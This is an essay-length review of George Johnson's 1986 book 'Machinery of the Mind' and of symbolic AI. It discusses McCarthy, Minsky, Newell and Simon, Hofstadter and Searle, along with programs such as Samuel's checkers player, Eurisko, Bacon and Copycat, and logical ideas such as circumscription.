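# George Johnson's portrait of symbolic AI and its founders in "Machinery of the Mind"

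## What is "Machinery of the Mind", and how did Johnson report it?

*Machinery of the Mind: Inside the New Science of Artificial Intelligence* (1986) is a survey of AI in the mid-1980s by the American science journalist George Johnson. Most researchers at the time pursued symbolic AI, which tries to produce intelligence by having a computer manipulate explicit symbols according to rules. A symbol is any mark that stands for something, such as the word "table" or the name of a disease. The people in the book include John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who started the field in the 1950s, and Roger Schank, a younger researcher at Yale University.

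### A fellowship, four articles and a book

Johnson, born in 1952, was a newspaper journalist before he wrote about AI. His résumé lists two journalism degrees and jobs at the *Albuquerque Journal* in the 1970s and the *Minneapolis Star*, which he left in April 1982. His first book, *Architects of Fear*, was about conspiracy theories in American politics. In 1984 he held a fellowship from the Alicia Patterson Foundation, which paid journalists to pursue a subject at length. According to Kirkus's review of *Machinery of the Mind* (1986), he spent that year on research and interviews. He joined the *New York Times* as an editor in December 1986, a few months after the book came out.

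Johnson wrote four articles for the fellowship, which the Alicia Patterson Foundation keeps in its online archive. "The Lure of Artificial Intelligence" introduces the field through programs that play games and hold conversations. "Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own" profiles a program by Douglas Lenat, a young professor at Stanford. "Thinking About Thinking" reports from a convention in Texas. "Solving the Problem of Meaning" opens in 1970, when NASA wanted to let geologists question a database of moon rocks without first learning to think like a computer.

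Johnson's convention report, *Thinking About Thinking* (1984), grew into chapter 1 of the book, with many sentences unchanged. The report quotes McCarthy on the slow progress of AI and notes that the remark came from an interview before the conference. The book keeps the remark but drops the note, so a reader will probably picture McCarthy speaking in the exhibition hall. The omission doesn't affect the quotation itself, but it hides that Johnson put the scene together partly from an earlier interview.

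Times Books, an imprint of Random House, published the hardback in September 1986. A paperback from Tempus and Microsoft Press followed a year later, and there were Italian and Japanese editions. Johnson complains on his website that the book is out of print, but only the paper editions are. Penguin Random House has listed an ebook, retitled *Machinery of Mind*, since November 2011.

The contents page of *Machinery of the Mind* lists a preface, a prologue, fifteen chapters and an epilogue. Chapter titles such as "The Meaning of Meaning", "Planning and Seeing", "The Finer Arts" and "In the Chinese Room" suggest the book's range, but not Johnson's opinions. According to Kirkus Reviews, the book has chapters on getting computers to handle ordinary language, translate, learn, perceive, and make art and music, and it also discusses Pentagon funding and international rivalry. Johnson has put the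 prologue and chapter 1 on his website. They cover pages 3 to 32, about a tenth of the main text. The other fourteen chapters and the epilogue are not on the site, so the free sources for Johnson's own opinions are those thirty pages and the fellowship articles.

### Austin, August 1984

Johnson opens chapter 1 of *Machinery of the Mind* with McCarthy rubbing his eyes at a computer terminal. McCarthy, a Stanford professor in his late fifties, was sitting in the exhibition hall at the annual convention of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, held at the University of Texas at Austin. He had just finished a year as the association's president. Earlier that day he had lectured on his thirty-year effort to give computers common sense, everyday knowledge such as the fact that a dropped glass may break. Now he was half listening to a salesman describe ART, the Automated Reasoning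 Tool, a program that helped programmers build expert systems. An expert system gives specialist advice, for example on a diagnosis or an oil well, by chaining together if-then rules that its builders drew from interviews with experts.

The association's first conference, in 1980, attracted about 800 people, most of them serious researchers and students. More than 3,000 came to Austin, two thirds of them from outside the academic community. By those figures, the number of academics had risen only modestly, to about a thousand, and nearly all the growth came from elsewhere. Johnson saw name tags from Mobil, Amoco, Rockwell International, the US Army and the US Missile Command. Some of these visitors were recruiting, but most had paid $175 a session for beginners' tutorials. Daniel Bobrow, who edited the journal *Artificial Intelligence*, described the scene to Johnson as "the people in suits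 and ties chasing the people with the bushy hair". AI researchers were scarce, since by Bobrow's count American universities produced only 25 to 30 new PhDs in the field each year.

Researchers mostly heard papers with titles like "Phenomenologically Plausible Parsing", while the corporate and military visitors preferred sessions such as "AI in the Marketplace". Opening the book in a trade hall shows the science at its most commercial. Johnson corrects for this by pointing out that most of the scientists had come to see old friends and talk over recent advances, and by spending much of the chapter on what they were trying to do.

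### Programs, search and rules of thumb

A program is a list of instructions, often thousands of lines long, that a computer follows to solve a problem. Most programs of the period did arithmetic or sorted lists of customers and stock. AI researchers wanted the machine to work on statements about the world, and Johnson (1984), in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*, gives the example of a robot that has to fetch a book from a table. The programmer describes the situation in symbols, as On(Book, Table), At(Table, X), At(Robot, Y). The programmer also states things that no person would bother to mention, such as that an object moved from X to Y is afterwards at Y. The goal is another statement, At(Robot, Book), which the computer tries to derive from the others by the rules of logic. If it finds a proof, the steps of the proof serve as a plan for the robot.

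The difficulty is how many ways the statements can combine. Johnson explains that doubling the number of starting statements squares the number of possible configurations, and tripling it cubes that number. This is exponential growth. If *n* statements allow *k*ⁿ combinations, then 2*n* statements allow *k*²ⁿ, which is (*k*ⁿ)². If a problem has a thousand combinations, doubling its starting statements gives a million, and tripling them gives a billion. Researchers call the full set of steps or combinations a program might have to examine its search space.

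In the first article for the Alicia Patterson Foundation, Johnson explains search through the checkers program that the computer scientist Arthur Samuel began developing in the late 1940s. The program's possible moves can be drawn as what computer scientists call a game tree. It starts with a box for the opening board. Lines run from that box to one for each move the first player could make, and from each of those to boxes for the opponent's replies. A machine can draw the complete tree for tic-tac-toe and never lose, but the tree for checkers is too large to draw in full. With ten choices at every turn, for example, the sixth level already holds a million positions. Samuel estimated that analyzing the entire game would take 10²¹ centuries.

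Samuel's program had to ignore most of the tree of possible moves, so it used heuristics, rules of thumb that usually help but guarantee nothing. It grew the tree only a few levels deep, then used formulas to judge which side would be ahead in each position it reached. It chose the move that came out best and stored what it had learned about the other moves. Samuel also gave it checkers masters' advice on 250,000 situations, coded on magnetic tape, and the program improved by comparing its own choices with theirs. By 1961 it played better than Samuel did. A year later it beat Robert Nealey, a nationally known player, who said he had not met such stiff competition since 1954, when he had last lost to a human being.

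Johnson did not take this to mean that the machine thought like Nealey. He observed that game programs still depended on searching rapidly through huge numbers of moves, many of which a person would dismiss at a glance. Human players searched at a tiny fraction of the speed and could still win, so masters had to be doing something that nobody yet knew how to program. This argument is sound about people, but it leaves open whether a machine would need the same ability to win.

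Lenat's Eurisko went further than Samuel's program because it worked out many of its own heuristics. Its best-known task was to design a fleet for Traveller, a war game in which each ship involves some fifty decisions and a fleet may have a hundred ships. There were too many possible fleets to try them all, so Eurisko fought about 10,000 simulated battles, changed its designs after each one and gradually arrived at its own rules, such as that more armour and smaller ships were better. Its fleet won the 1981 national tournament. Lenat, who had removed mistakes along the way, gave himself 60 per cent of the credit and the program 40 per cent.

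### Why Lisp suited the work

Almost all of these programs were written in Lisp (short for List Processing), the language McCarthy invented at MIT in the late 1950s. Johnson compares a programming language to a system of numerals, which can make arithmetic easier or harder. Multiplying two four-digit numbers, for example, is hard in Roman numerals. He gives two main reasons why Lisp helped.

Lisp allocated memory as a program needed it and released it afterwards. In many other languages, the programmer had to decide how much memory a program would use and reserve it before the program ran. This was not much of a burden for a payroll program, but someone writing a program to explore a search space could hardly know beforehand how large its structures would grow.

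The other reason is stranger, and Johnson emphasizes it more. Conventional computing kept instructions and data apart, but in Lisp both have the same form, words or other symbols inside parentheses. The expression (+ 2 3), for instance, is both an instruction to add two numbers and a list of three items that another program can take apart, change and put back together. A Lisp program can therefore read and write programs, and it can inspect and alter itself while it runs. When Lenat gave Eurisko a set of concepts about Lisp, it modified parts of itself to make them more efficient.

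Johnson then suggests that this opened the possibility of software that "was aware of its own existence". That is a large inference, because nothing in the design of Lisp shows that a program's access to the text of its own instructions amounts to awareness. Johnson presents the idea only as a possibility, but this is one of the places where he takes on the excitement of the people he was interviewing.

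Johnson is more sober about Lisp's slowness. A computer's hardware can process only strings of 1s and 0s, so another program has to translate everything the programmer writes, and the more convenient a language is for people, the more work the translation takes. Large Lisp programs ran slowly on the university mainframes that many users shared. In 1973 a group at MIT began to design the Lisp machine, a computer built specially for the language, and in 1980 its inventors formed two rival companies to sell it. Those companies were looking for buyers beyond the universities, among the kind of firm whose name tags Johnson read in Austin in 1984.

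### From Dartmouth to three laboratories

Johnson traces the field's name to a funding request that McCarthy made to the Rockefeller Foundation in the mid-1950s, while he was teaching mathematics at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire. McCarthy asked the foundation to pay for a summer meeting on the idea that intelligence could "be so precisely described that a machine can be made to simulate it". The foundation agreed, and the meeting took place in 1956. Johnson's quotation omits part of the proposal, which applied the conjecture to "every aspect of learning or any other feature of intelligence" and so committed McCarthy and his co-proposers to mechanising each part of the mind. They hoped that ten people working for two months could make a significant advance on at least one of several problems, including getting machines to use language and to improve themselves. Johnson thought little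 tangible came of the meeting, and he treats it as a landmark because of who was there.

Johnson lists McCarthy, Minsky, Simon and Newell among the organisers of the meeting, but he is right only about the first two. McCarthy and Minsky signed the proposal with Nathaniel Rochester of IBM and Claude Shannon of Bell Laboratories, the founder of information theory. Newell and Simon took part in the meeting but did not sign the proposal. The mistake was easy to make, and Kirkus Reviews repeated it. It makes the story neater than it was, because it leaves out two men from industrial research and makes the organisers the same four people who went on to found the leading university laboratories.

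In Johnson's account, Minsky and McCarthy founded the laboratory at MIT. McCarthy left in 1963, by Johnson's dating, to start his own group at Stanford, and Simon and Newell built up the programme at what became Carnegie-Mellon University in Pittsburgh. Thirty years after Dartmouth, these three were still the field's leading centres, and many of the principal American researchers had trained under at least one of the four men.

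### Reception

The trade reviewers liked the book. Kirkus Reviews called Johnson "a first-rate guide" and placed the book beside Margaret Boden's *Artificial Intelligence and Natural Man*, an established survey by a British philosopher. It also took the book's message to be that AI was "a growth industry", which is an odd reading because researchers in the first chapter worry that their funding will collapse. Publishers Weekly, in September 1986, thought the book indispensable for interested readers and called it "clear, comprehensive and provocative", though "necessarily inconclusive". The publisher's description of the ebook nearly repeats that review's sentence, with "hefty" changed to "fascinating", so it hardly counts as a separate opinion.

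Johnson quotes newspaper reviews of the book on his website. Lee Dembart in the *Los Angeles Times* found it "solid, well-researched, honest", and Jerry Pournelle and Barbara Clifford in the *Washington Post* called it the best general survey they had come across. An author will pick favorable quotations for his own website, so these carry less weight than the two full reviews.

The warmest praise on that page comes from Douglas Hofstadter, the computer scientist who won a Pulitzer Prize for *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. He commended Johnson for showing "how easy it is to be misled by hype and slick demos". Hofstadter is also one of the book's subjects. In chapter 1 he walks through the Austin exhibition hall and is appalled that the companies behave as if AI already existed. Johnson then describes Hofstadter's project, a program meant to unscramble MEPTUCRO into COMPUTER by a process closer to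 intuition than to checking all 40,320 arrangements of the letters against a dictionary. He presents Hofstadter as a rallying point for younger researchers who thought the field's elders had taken the wrong approach. Hofstadter was well placed to judge whether Johnson had understood the work, but Johnson had also treated his side of the argument sympathetically.

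## What did it mean to say that thinking is the processing of symbols?

Johnson argues for symbolic AI before he introduces any of the researchers. In the prologue of *Machinery of the Mind*, he asks readers to imagine waking up as a very sophisticated computer, or at least with the power to watch their own minds at work. He then follows them through an ordinary day and proposes a mechanism for each thing they do.

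### From an umbrella to a diagnosis

Johnson asks the reader to imagine being halfway down the stairs and remembering an umbrella left in the apartment. Going back might mean missing the subway, and going on might mean getting wet. The reader acts on a hunch and runs back up. Johnson suggests that the hunch could be a calculation too fast to notice. It draws on last night's forecast, the light outside and a thousand earlier September mornings, and the reader goes back because the possibility of rain scores 9 points and missing the subway scores 8. To account for differences between people, Johnson adds dials for the fear of being late and the dislike of rain, and allows as many more as the job requires.

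Johnson asks the reader to imagine being a doctor whose patient complains of a burning stomach. Ulcers, cancer, cirrhosis and nerves have overlapping symptoms, so the doctor asks questions whose answers lead to further questions. Johnson admits that experienced doctors don't run through a complete checklist, because they learn to recognize recurring patterns of symptoms that can suggest a diagnosis almost at once. He still thinks that even the most complex medical decision might be broken down into thousands of "microdecisions", with numbers to allow for uncertainty, and that a computer could combine them to reach the same diagnosis. On this view, a brilliant diagnostician may simply have read more, retained more and recalled it faster.

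Johnson concludes that intelligence "might be described mechanistically" if the reader may break a thought into any number of pieces and assume an overwhelmingly complex system to coordinate them. Anyone who accepts this argument, he writes, believes that artificial intelligence is possible. In the earlier umbrella example, he had granted that the mind may not work this way and claimed only that it "could be modeled that way, if the simulation were fine enough".

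He needed that caution, because a description can fit something perfectly without matching how it works. Astronomers can calculate where Mars will be next year, for example, even though the planet itself doesn't calculate anything. The umbrella example is weaker still, since nobody measured the 9 and the 8. Johnson picked numbers to suit the choice he had given the reader, and he could have swapped them if the reader had run for the train instead. Any choice can be made to fit with enough adjustable numbers, so the fit doesn't show that the mind keeps scores. The prologue does support the more modest conclusion that if someone could specify completely how a person's choices depend on what that person has seen and remembered, engineers could in principle build a machine that made the same choices.

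Even this doesn't single out symbols. One morning the reader buys the *Post* instead of the usual *Times*. Someone at a party had called the reader an elitist, and the sting built up for days like static electricity until it jerked the reader's arm one foot to the right. Johnson notes that a counter in a digital computer could imitate the build-up. But a charge that leaps a gap isn't a statement about anything, so a mind made of such charges would be a machine but not a processor of symbols in any interesting sense.

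### Newell and Simon's hypothesis

Newell and Simon made a more specific claim about the kind of machine a mind must be. They set it out in their Turing Award lecture in October 1975. In *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (1976), they call the machine a physical symbol system. Johnson doesn't use that term in the prologue or chapter 1, but he describes a similar belief. He writes in chapter 1 that AI researchers assumed intelligence to be a complex processing of information, and saw both brains and computers as information processors.

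Newell and Simon defined a symbol as a physical pattern that can occur as a component of an expression. An expression, or symbol structure, consists of symbols in some physical relation, such as one next to another. In the robot example from Johnson's article on Eurisko, Book and Table are symbols and On(Book, Table) is an expression. The machine also has processes that create, modify, copy and destroy expressions.

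An expression designates an object if the machine can use the expression to affect the object or to behave in ways that depend on the object. For a robot with a working arm, the symbol Book designates a book if the robot can use it to find the book and pick it up. The object can also be another expression in the machine's memory, which the machine reaches through the first. The machine can interpret an expression if the expression designates a process and the machine can carry that process out, as a computer does when it runs a stored program. Newell and Simon add further conditions, for example that a symbol may designate any expression. They stress that none of this is exotic, since every general-purpose computer comes close to the definition and Lisp comes closer.

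Their hypothesis is that a physical symbol system "has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". "Necessary" means that anything with general intelligence, including a person, will turn out on analysis to be a physical symbol system. "Sufficient" means that any such system, if large enough, can be organized to show general intelligence. General intelligent action has the same scope as human action. In any real situation, the system can do what suits its own ends and the demands of its surroundings, within some limits of speed and complexity.

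The hypothesis goes well beyond Johnson's prologue. Newell and Simon knew the general argument that a universal computer can carry out any specified computation, and they said they were claiming much more. They proposed a particular architecture for intelligence and accepted that the proposal could be false. They compared it to the germ theory of disease, which helps doctors know what kind of cause to look for and remains useful even though germs don't cause every disease. The comparison is generous to their hypothesis, because a few diseases without germs do the germ theory little harm, but a single intelligent creature that wasn't a symbol system would refute the claim that intelligence requires one.

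Newell and Simon offered different evidence for each half of their claim. For sufficiency, they pointed to twenty years of programs that played games, scheduled work or handled some English. These programs are evidence, but only about the tasks they perform. Failures are weak evidence against sufficiency, because a defender can always reply that nobody has yet organized the system properly. For necessity, they pointed to psychology. Researchers had asked people to think aloud while solving problems, and had then written programs that went through similar steps. This is better than choosing a 9 and an 8 to fit, because the programmer has independent recordings to match, but it covers only thinking that people can put into words. Their third argument was that no rival theory was equally specific, which could stop being true as soon as someone produced one.

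### Search and the choice of representation

Newell and Simon's second hypothesis is that a machine that processes symbols solves problems by heuristic search. It generates symbol structures and modifies them step by step until one is a solution. On this account, a problem consists of a test that recognizes a solution and a generator that produces candidates. Chess has a test for a winning position, but nobody has a generator that produces only winning moves.

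Newell and Simon illustrate intelligent search with the equation AX + B = CX + D. A stupid generator would try one number after another. A better one compares the equation with the form that a solution must have, X = some expression, and removes the differences. It subtracts CX from both sides, then B, and divides by what is left in front of X, which gives X = (D − B)/(A − C) without a wrong step. They call this means-ends analysis, and it explains why they don't equate intelligence with the amount of searching. Chess programs of the time examined as many as a million branches, while grandmasters seldom considered more than a hundred. Newell and Simon attribute the difference largely to stored knowledge, and estimate that a master recognizes about 50,000 patterns on the board.

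Newell and Simon acknowledged a gap in this account. The discovery of representations that make a problem easier to solve was, they wrote, "largely unexplored territory". Suppose someone cuts two diagonally opposite corners off a checkerboard and asks whether 31 dominoes can cover the remaining 62 squares. Trying every arrangement would take what Newell and Simon called "heavenly patience". But the missing corners have the same colour, and every domino covers one square of each colour, so the dominoes can't cover the board. The solver finds this answer by counting colours instead of considering positions. Critics would return to the question of how such representations are discovered, which also affects how much significance to give Simon's best-known program of the period.

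### Bacon and the planets

In chapter 1, Johnson writes that Simon and his colleagues had a program, Bacon, that could rediscover famous scientific laws from "a ream of experimental data". He names no other member of the team. Langley alone introduced the program in *BACON* (1977), and Simon, Langley and Bradshaw described it more fully in *Scientific Discovery as Problem Solving* (1981). Both Johnson and Simon's team use Kepler's third law as an example. It relates a planet's distance from the Sun, D, to its period, P, the time it takes to complete an orbit.

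Langley and Zytkow (1988), in *Data-Driven Approaches to Empirical Discovery*, state the program's three basic rules. If two quantities rise together, the program divides one by the other. If one rises while the other falls, it multiplies them. If a quantity stays nearly constant, the program proposes that the quantity always has that value. Three of the six planets that Simon and his colleagues used are enough to show how the rules work.

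| Planet | D (Earth = 1) | P (days) | D/P × 10³ | D²/P × 10³ | D³/P² × 10⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 0.387 | 87.96 | 4.401 | 1.704 | 7.50 |
| Earth | 1.000 | 365.26 | 2.738 | 2.738 | 7.50 |
| Jupiter | 5.209 | 4,340.49 | 1.200 | 6.250 | 7.50 |

The periods (P) rise with the distances (D), so the program computes D/P. That ratio falls as D rises, so the program multiplies the two and gets D²/P. D²/P rises as D/P falls, so the program multiplies these and gets D³/P², which is constant. The cube of the distance is therefore proportional to the square of the period, which is Kepler's law.

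For this law, Johnson's "ream" of data was twelve very clean numbers, two for each planet. Simon and colleagues describe them as data that Kepler might have gathered, but someone probably calculated them from the law. Jupiter takes about 4,333 days to go round the Sun, a week less than in the table, yet the last column still comes out at 7.50 because the distance in the table is also slightly too large. Such clean data made the task easier, since the program could ignore only small errors.

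Bacon's work on heat is more impressive, because it had to introduce a new concept. In the early eighteenth century, experimenters found that hot mercury warms cold water much less than an equal volume of hot water does. According to *Studying Scientific Discovery by Computer Simulation* (Bradshaw, Langley and Simon, 1983), the results puzzled people for decades, until the Scottish chemist Joseph Black explained them in about 1760. The program received temperatures, masses and the names of the substances. A name can't go into an equation, so the program assigned each substance a number, calculated it from some of the mixtures and found that the same number worked in others. If water has the value 1, mercury has about 0.03. Black called this property specific heat.

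Johnson seems to have mistaken which Bacon the program was named after. Right after saying that the team called it Bacon, he introduces Roger Bacon, the thirteenth-century philosopher, as a founder of modern science. He doesn't quite say that the program was named after him, but he strongly implies it. Langley, Zytkow and colleagues (1984) write in *The Search for Regularity* that the name honours Sir Francis Bacon (1561–1626). Francis Bacon also fits better, because he argued for building general laws from collected observations, and Simon's team called their method "Baconian induction".

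Simon and colleagues concluded from their work on Bacon that scientific discovery is a special case of ordinary problem solving. They conceded that by 1981 the program had discovered nothing new to science, and that until it did, critics could say its programmers had built the answers in. They also didn't claim that it retraced Kepler's steps. Langley and colleagues wanted methods sufficient to make such discoveries, whatever the historical details. Johnson distinguishes modelling a mind from describing how it really works, and the team mostly claimed only to be modelling.

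*Laboratory Replication of Scientific Discovery Processes* reports a later experiment that gave some support to the stronger claim. Researchers gave 14 people the planetary figures in two unlabelled columns. Four found Kepler's law and a fifth came very close, using rules of thumb similar to the program's. So at least some people given this task do behave rather like Bacon. Kepler's own situation was different. He had been looking for a pattern in the planets' distances and periods since the 1590s, and had to work out for himself which quantities belonged together. Bacon searched well, but within a representation that people had supplied. Hofstadter, David Chalmers and Robert French made this complaint in a 1992 paper on perception and analogy, arguing that the programmers had done much of the discovering in advance by choosing the two relevant columns.

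### Searle's Chinese room

The philosopher John Searle attacked a different part of the programme in "Minds, Brains, and Programs" (1980), using the story-understanding programs of Schank's group at Yale as his main example. Such a program might read that a man ordered a hamburger, found it burned and stormed out without paying. Asked whether the man ate the hamburger, it would answer that he didn't, even though that isn't in the story. Some researchers said that the program understood the story.

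Searle imagined himself locked in a room with boxes of Chinese writing, which he can't read, and a rulebook in English. People outside pass in a story and some questions, all in Chinese. He matches the characters by their shapes, follows the rules and passes out other characters, which are excellent answers to the questions. To the people outside he seems to know Chinese, yet he understands none of it. He does everything a computer does when it runs a program, so running a program can't be enough for understanding.

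This doesn't quite contradict Newell and Simon's hypothesis, which is about intelligent action. They wrote that people can recognize such action by its effects, whoever or whatever performs it, and the room has the right effects. Searle was attacking the further belief that the right program would literally have a mind. Johnson reports that belief in chapter 1, where he writes that AI researchers expected computers to think, not just to model thought as they already modelled tropical storms. Searle answered that nobody expects a simulated rainstorm to get anyone wet. The reply is that simulating some things does mean doing them. A computer that simulates addition really adds, and the question is whether thinking is more like addition or rain.

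Several AI researchers answered Searle that the man is only one part of the system, and that the understanding belongs to the whole, including the rulebook and the stores of characters. Searle replied that the man could memorize the rules, do all the work in his head, and still not understand Chinese. Defenders can then say that his head would contain two systems, one that understands Chinese and one that understands only English. This reply sounds odd, but it exposes a gap in Searle's argument, because the man could fail to understand Chinese even if the whole process understood it. The reply doesn't show that the process understands anything.

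Others proposed putting the computer in a robot, with cameras and arms, so that its word for hamburger would have some connection with hamburgers. Newell and Simon's definition of designation gives this reply some support. Under it, a symbol designates an object only if the machine can affect the object or respond to it, and nothing in the sealed room responds to a hamburger. Searle answered that the camera would send in more characters, which would mean as little to the man as the others. If meaning is only designation in Newell and Simon's sense, the robot's word has meaning. Searle thought that meaning required something more, which brains produce but programs alone do not.

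### Hofstadter and the level below symbols

Hofstadter rejected Searle's argument and was certain that machines could think, but he objected to the level at which Newell and Simon looked for intelligence. Chapter 1 of *Machinery of the Mind* illustrates the problem with the letter A, which people recognize in Gothic type, in Helvetica and in almost any handwriting. Johnson quotes Hofstadter's remark that the principal problem of AI is "What are the letters 'a' and 'i'?" A program that begins with the symbol A already in its memory skips the difficult part, which is recognizing the letter.

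Johnson writes that Hofstadter published a paper the year before the Austin convention criticizing the field for ignoring such problems, and that veterans including Newell denounced him for it. This was probably "Artificial Intelligence: Subcognition as Computation" (1983), which Hofstadter later reprinted in *Metamagical Themas*. Simon had said that everything of interest in cognition happens above a tenth of a second, about the time it takes to recognize one's mother. Hofstadter said the opposite, that everything of interest happens below it. He compared the brain to an ant colony. No ant knows what the colony is doing and no central ant directs the others, but the colony as a whole behaves sensibly. He thought concepts emerge in the same way from huge numbers of small events that don't stand for anything themselves.

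Johnson doesn't give Newell's side of the quarrel, but Newell's earlier work contains parts of an answer. He and Simon had already accepted in 1976 that human eyes and ears have special parallel machinery, and that this accounts for some of people's advantage in perception. They could therefore treat recognizing an A as a job for the senses, which pass a finished symbol to the mind. Newell also knew that his use of the word "symbol" was open to question, and in *Physical symbol systems* (1980) he called it a hypothesis that his technical notion covers the symbols people use every day. Hofstadter in effect denied that hypothesis. He thought it was a mistake to separate perceiving from thinking, because people keep changing how they see a problem while they work on it, as with the checkerboard.

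His Copycat project, which he described in 1984 and later developed with Melanie Mitchell, tried to build this into a program. Copycat solves analogies between strings of letters. If abc changes to abd, what should happen to ijk? Most people replace the last letter with its successor and answer ijl. The same question about xyz is harder, because z has no successor. One can give the rather literal answer xyd, or notice that xyz is abc seen from the other end of the alphabet. Then "last" becomes "first", "successor" becomes "predecessor", and the answer is wyz. Copycat doesn't start with a fixed description of the strings. As it searches for an answer, many small procedures, chosen partly at random, build and break up groups of letters, and its description of the problem changes.

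Copycat was written in Lisp and ran on an ordinary computer, so a defender of Newell and Simon could count it as a physical symbol system. That would preserve their claim that such a system is sufficient for intelligence, but the claim would then offer little guidance on how to build a mind. Their claim that such a system is necessary is harder to defend this way, because Hofstadter's point was that the symbols in the Lisp code aren't the concepts the program uses to find a resemblance. Copycat couldn't settle the dispute, since it worked only on short strings of letters and never had to recognize the letters themselves, which it received already identified.

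## How does Johnson portray the founders, and what did they expect?

The founders whom Hofstadter opposed also disagreed with one another about how a mind works and how to build one. In chapter 1 of *Machinery of the Mind*, Johnson writes mostly about McCarthy, Minsky, Schank and Edward Feigenbaum, McCarthy's younger colleague at Stanford. Simon appears briefly and Newell hardly at all.

### McCarthy and the broken wing

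Johnson describes McCarthy as quiet and reserved, with a thick beard and thick glasses. When he lectured under a spotlight, he looked "like a prophet in a business suit". People in the field told stories about him walking away mid-conversation to follow a train of thought. McCarthy politely insisted the stories were exaggerated, and Johnson found him more shy than arrogant. After patiently explaining his research, he relaxed and told science-fiction tales about computers and people. His parents had been Marxists, but his own politics had moved from liberal to conservative, and he publicly opposed colleagues who criticized the Pentagon's funding of AI.

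McCarthy wanted to state common sense as a fairly short list of axioms, statements that a program takes as true, and let the program deduce everything else. Johnson compares this to the way all of literature lies dormant in the alphabet and the rules of grammar and spelling. The comparison makes the job sound too easy, because letters and rules also permit endless nonsense, whereas McCarthy needed axioms that led only to conclusions a sensible person would draw.

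Johnson illustrates the difficulty with an example about birds. A program given "All birds can fly" and "A sparrow is a bird" can deduce that sparrows can fly. If it is then told that one sparrow has a broken wing, it will still deduce that this sparrow can fly. The programmer could change the rule to "All birds can fly unless they have broken wings", but that leaves out newborn birds, dead birds, and birds in tiny boxes or in a vacuum. Johnson thought even a thousand programmers couldn't anticipate all the special cases. He writes that McCarthy was working on a new kind of logic to deal with them, but he doesn't explain in chapter 1 how it worked.

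In *A Bird Can Fly*, McCarthy (1982) gave another reason why a longer list isn't enough. People can always think of exceptions that nobody has heard of before, so a complete list can't be part of anyone's common sense. He called this the qualification problem. It arises because in ordinary deduction, adding a premise never invalidates a conclusion. People withdraw conclusions all the time when they learn something new, and logicians call such reasoning non-monotonic.

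McCarthy's own version was circumscription. *Circumscription*, his first paper on the method, starts from the observation that people often jump to the conclusion that the things they know to have some property are the only things that have it. He later gave the example of a customer who orders a birdcage and receives one without a top. The customer needn't pay, even though nobody said the bird could fly, but should have mentioned it if the bird is a penguin.

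McCarthy (1985), in *Applications of Circumscription to Formalizing Common Sense Knowledge*, wrote the rule about birds like this:

bird(x) ∧ ¬ab(aspect2(x)) → flies(x)

In words, a bird flies unless it is abnormal (ab) in a certain respect, which McCarthy labelled aspect2. He kept different aspects apart because a bird that can't fly may still be normal in other ways, such as having feathers. He needed two more axioms for each kind of flightless bird. The same pattern works for Johnson's injured sparrow, if broken-wing(x) means that x is a bird with a broken wing:

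broken-wing(x) → ab(aspect2(x))

broken-wing(x) ∧ ¬ab(aspect9(x)) → ¬flies(x)

The first stops the program from using the general rule about birds. The second lets it conclude that the injured bird can't fly, but allows exceptions to the exception. McCarthy imagined, for example, an ostrich that could fly in low gravity and very dense air.

These axioms don't yet show that a healthy sparrow can fly, because nobody has told the program that the sparrow is normal. Circumscription fills this gap by assuming as few abnormalities as the facts allow. If A(ab, flies) stands for all the axioms together, the extra condition, in slightly simplified notation, is:

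for every ab′ and flies′, if A(ab′, flies′) and ab′ ⊆ ab, then ab′ = ab

Here ab′ and flies′ are any other choice of which things are abnormal and which things fly. The condition rejects a choice if the axioms would still hold with some of its abnormalities removed. The axioms don't require the healthy sparrow to be abnormal, so the program concludes that it flies. Once the broken wing is added, the axioms make the sparrow abnormal, so the program drops its old conclusion and infers that the sparrow can't fly.

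With this method, a program can be right about an ordinary sparrow without the programmer mentioning vacuums, but it will be wrong about a sparrow in a vacuum until someone adds a fact about vacuums. McCarthy also found that the answer depended on which terms the program could reinterpret. If it could change what counted as a bird, an ostrich, a penguin or a canary, it could eliminate every abnormality by concluding that there were no birds. Someone therefore had to specify which terms could vary. McCarthy proposed keeping these instructions in a separate "policy" database, and admitted that this was somewhat unsatisfactory.

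Johnson gives two figures for how many axioms common sense would need. In *Thinking About Thinking*, he writes that McCarthy hoped for a system with perhaps no more than 100,000 rules. In *Machinery of the Mind*, McCarthy hopes that "ten thousand or so" will be enough. The figures don't contradict each other, since the first is an upper limit, but Johnson doesn't explain the change. The difference could greatly affect a program that searches for proofs. Under the growth rule in Johnson's article on Eurisko, having ten times as many axioms raises the number of possible combinations to the tenth power. Ten thousand axioms would also be used up quickly if every kind of flightless bird required two.

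### Minsky's tower of blocks

Johnson describes Minsky as a short, bald man with a cherubic smile who often seemed as excited about his students' ideas as about his own. Minsky had become something of a father figure to young researchers, and Johnson credits him with the openness and camaraderie of the MIT laboratory. Minsky told Johnson that a decade often passed between one step in AI and the next. He said that someone who watched a single plant would see nothing happen, but "if you have a whole garden, then it's not so bad".

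At Austin, Minsky taught one of the tutorials for beginners. He was finishing a book on the Society of Mind, his theory that intelligence comes from the interaction of many fairly simple processes, or agents. His example was a child building a tower of blocks. An agent called BUILDER calls on others, such as SEE, which recognizes the blocks. GET and PUT handle the blocks by calling on GRASP and MOVE. Each agent is like a small computer program with hardly any intelligence of its own. GRASP, for instance, can close a hand around a block but has no information about towers. Minsky thought that intelligence emerges when millions of such agents work together.

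The example shows how a large task can break down into small ones. It does less to explain how intelligence could emerge from the agents, because BUILDER starts out in charge, with its goal already set. A child also gets hungry or bored, and then other agents will need the same hands. Johnson's short summary doesn't explain how the society would settle such a conflict.

Minsky called the mind a "kludge", a hacker's word for a mishmash of parts thrown together because they work. In the mind's case, evolution had assembled the parts. If he was right, a compact set of axioms would be a poor description of how people think. Johnson mentions that Minsky objected to McCarthy's reliance on logic, but he doesn't connect this with the bird example. Minsky had used birds and their exceptions to attack logic in his 1982 presidential address to the American Association for Artificial Intelligence. McCarthy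 wrote *A Bird Can Fly* as a reply, and had to improve circumscription to make the example work.

McCarthy argued in the reply that other ways of representing knowledge had similar difficulties and often turned out to be equivalent to parts of ordinary logic. He also thought logic had an advantage because a fact expressed in it isn't tied to one purpose, so a program can use the fact to pursue goals that nobody had in mind when they wrote it down.

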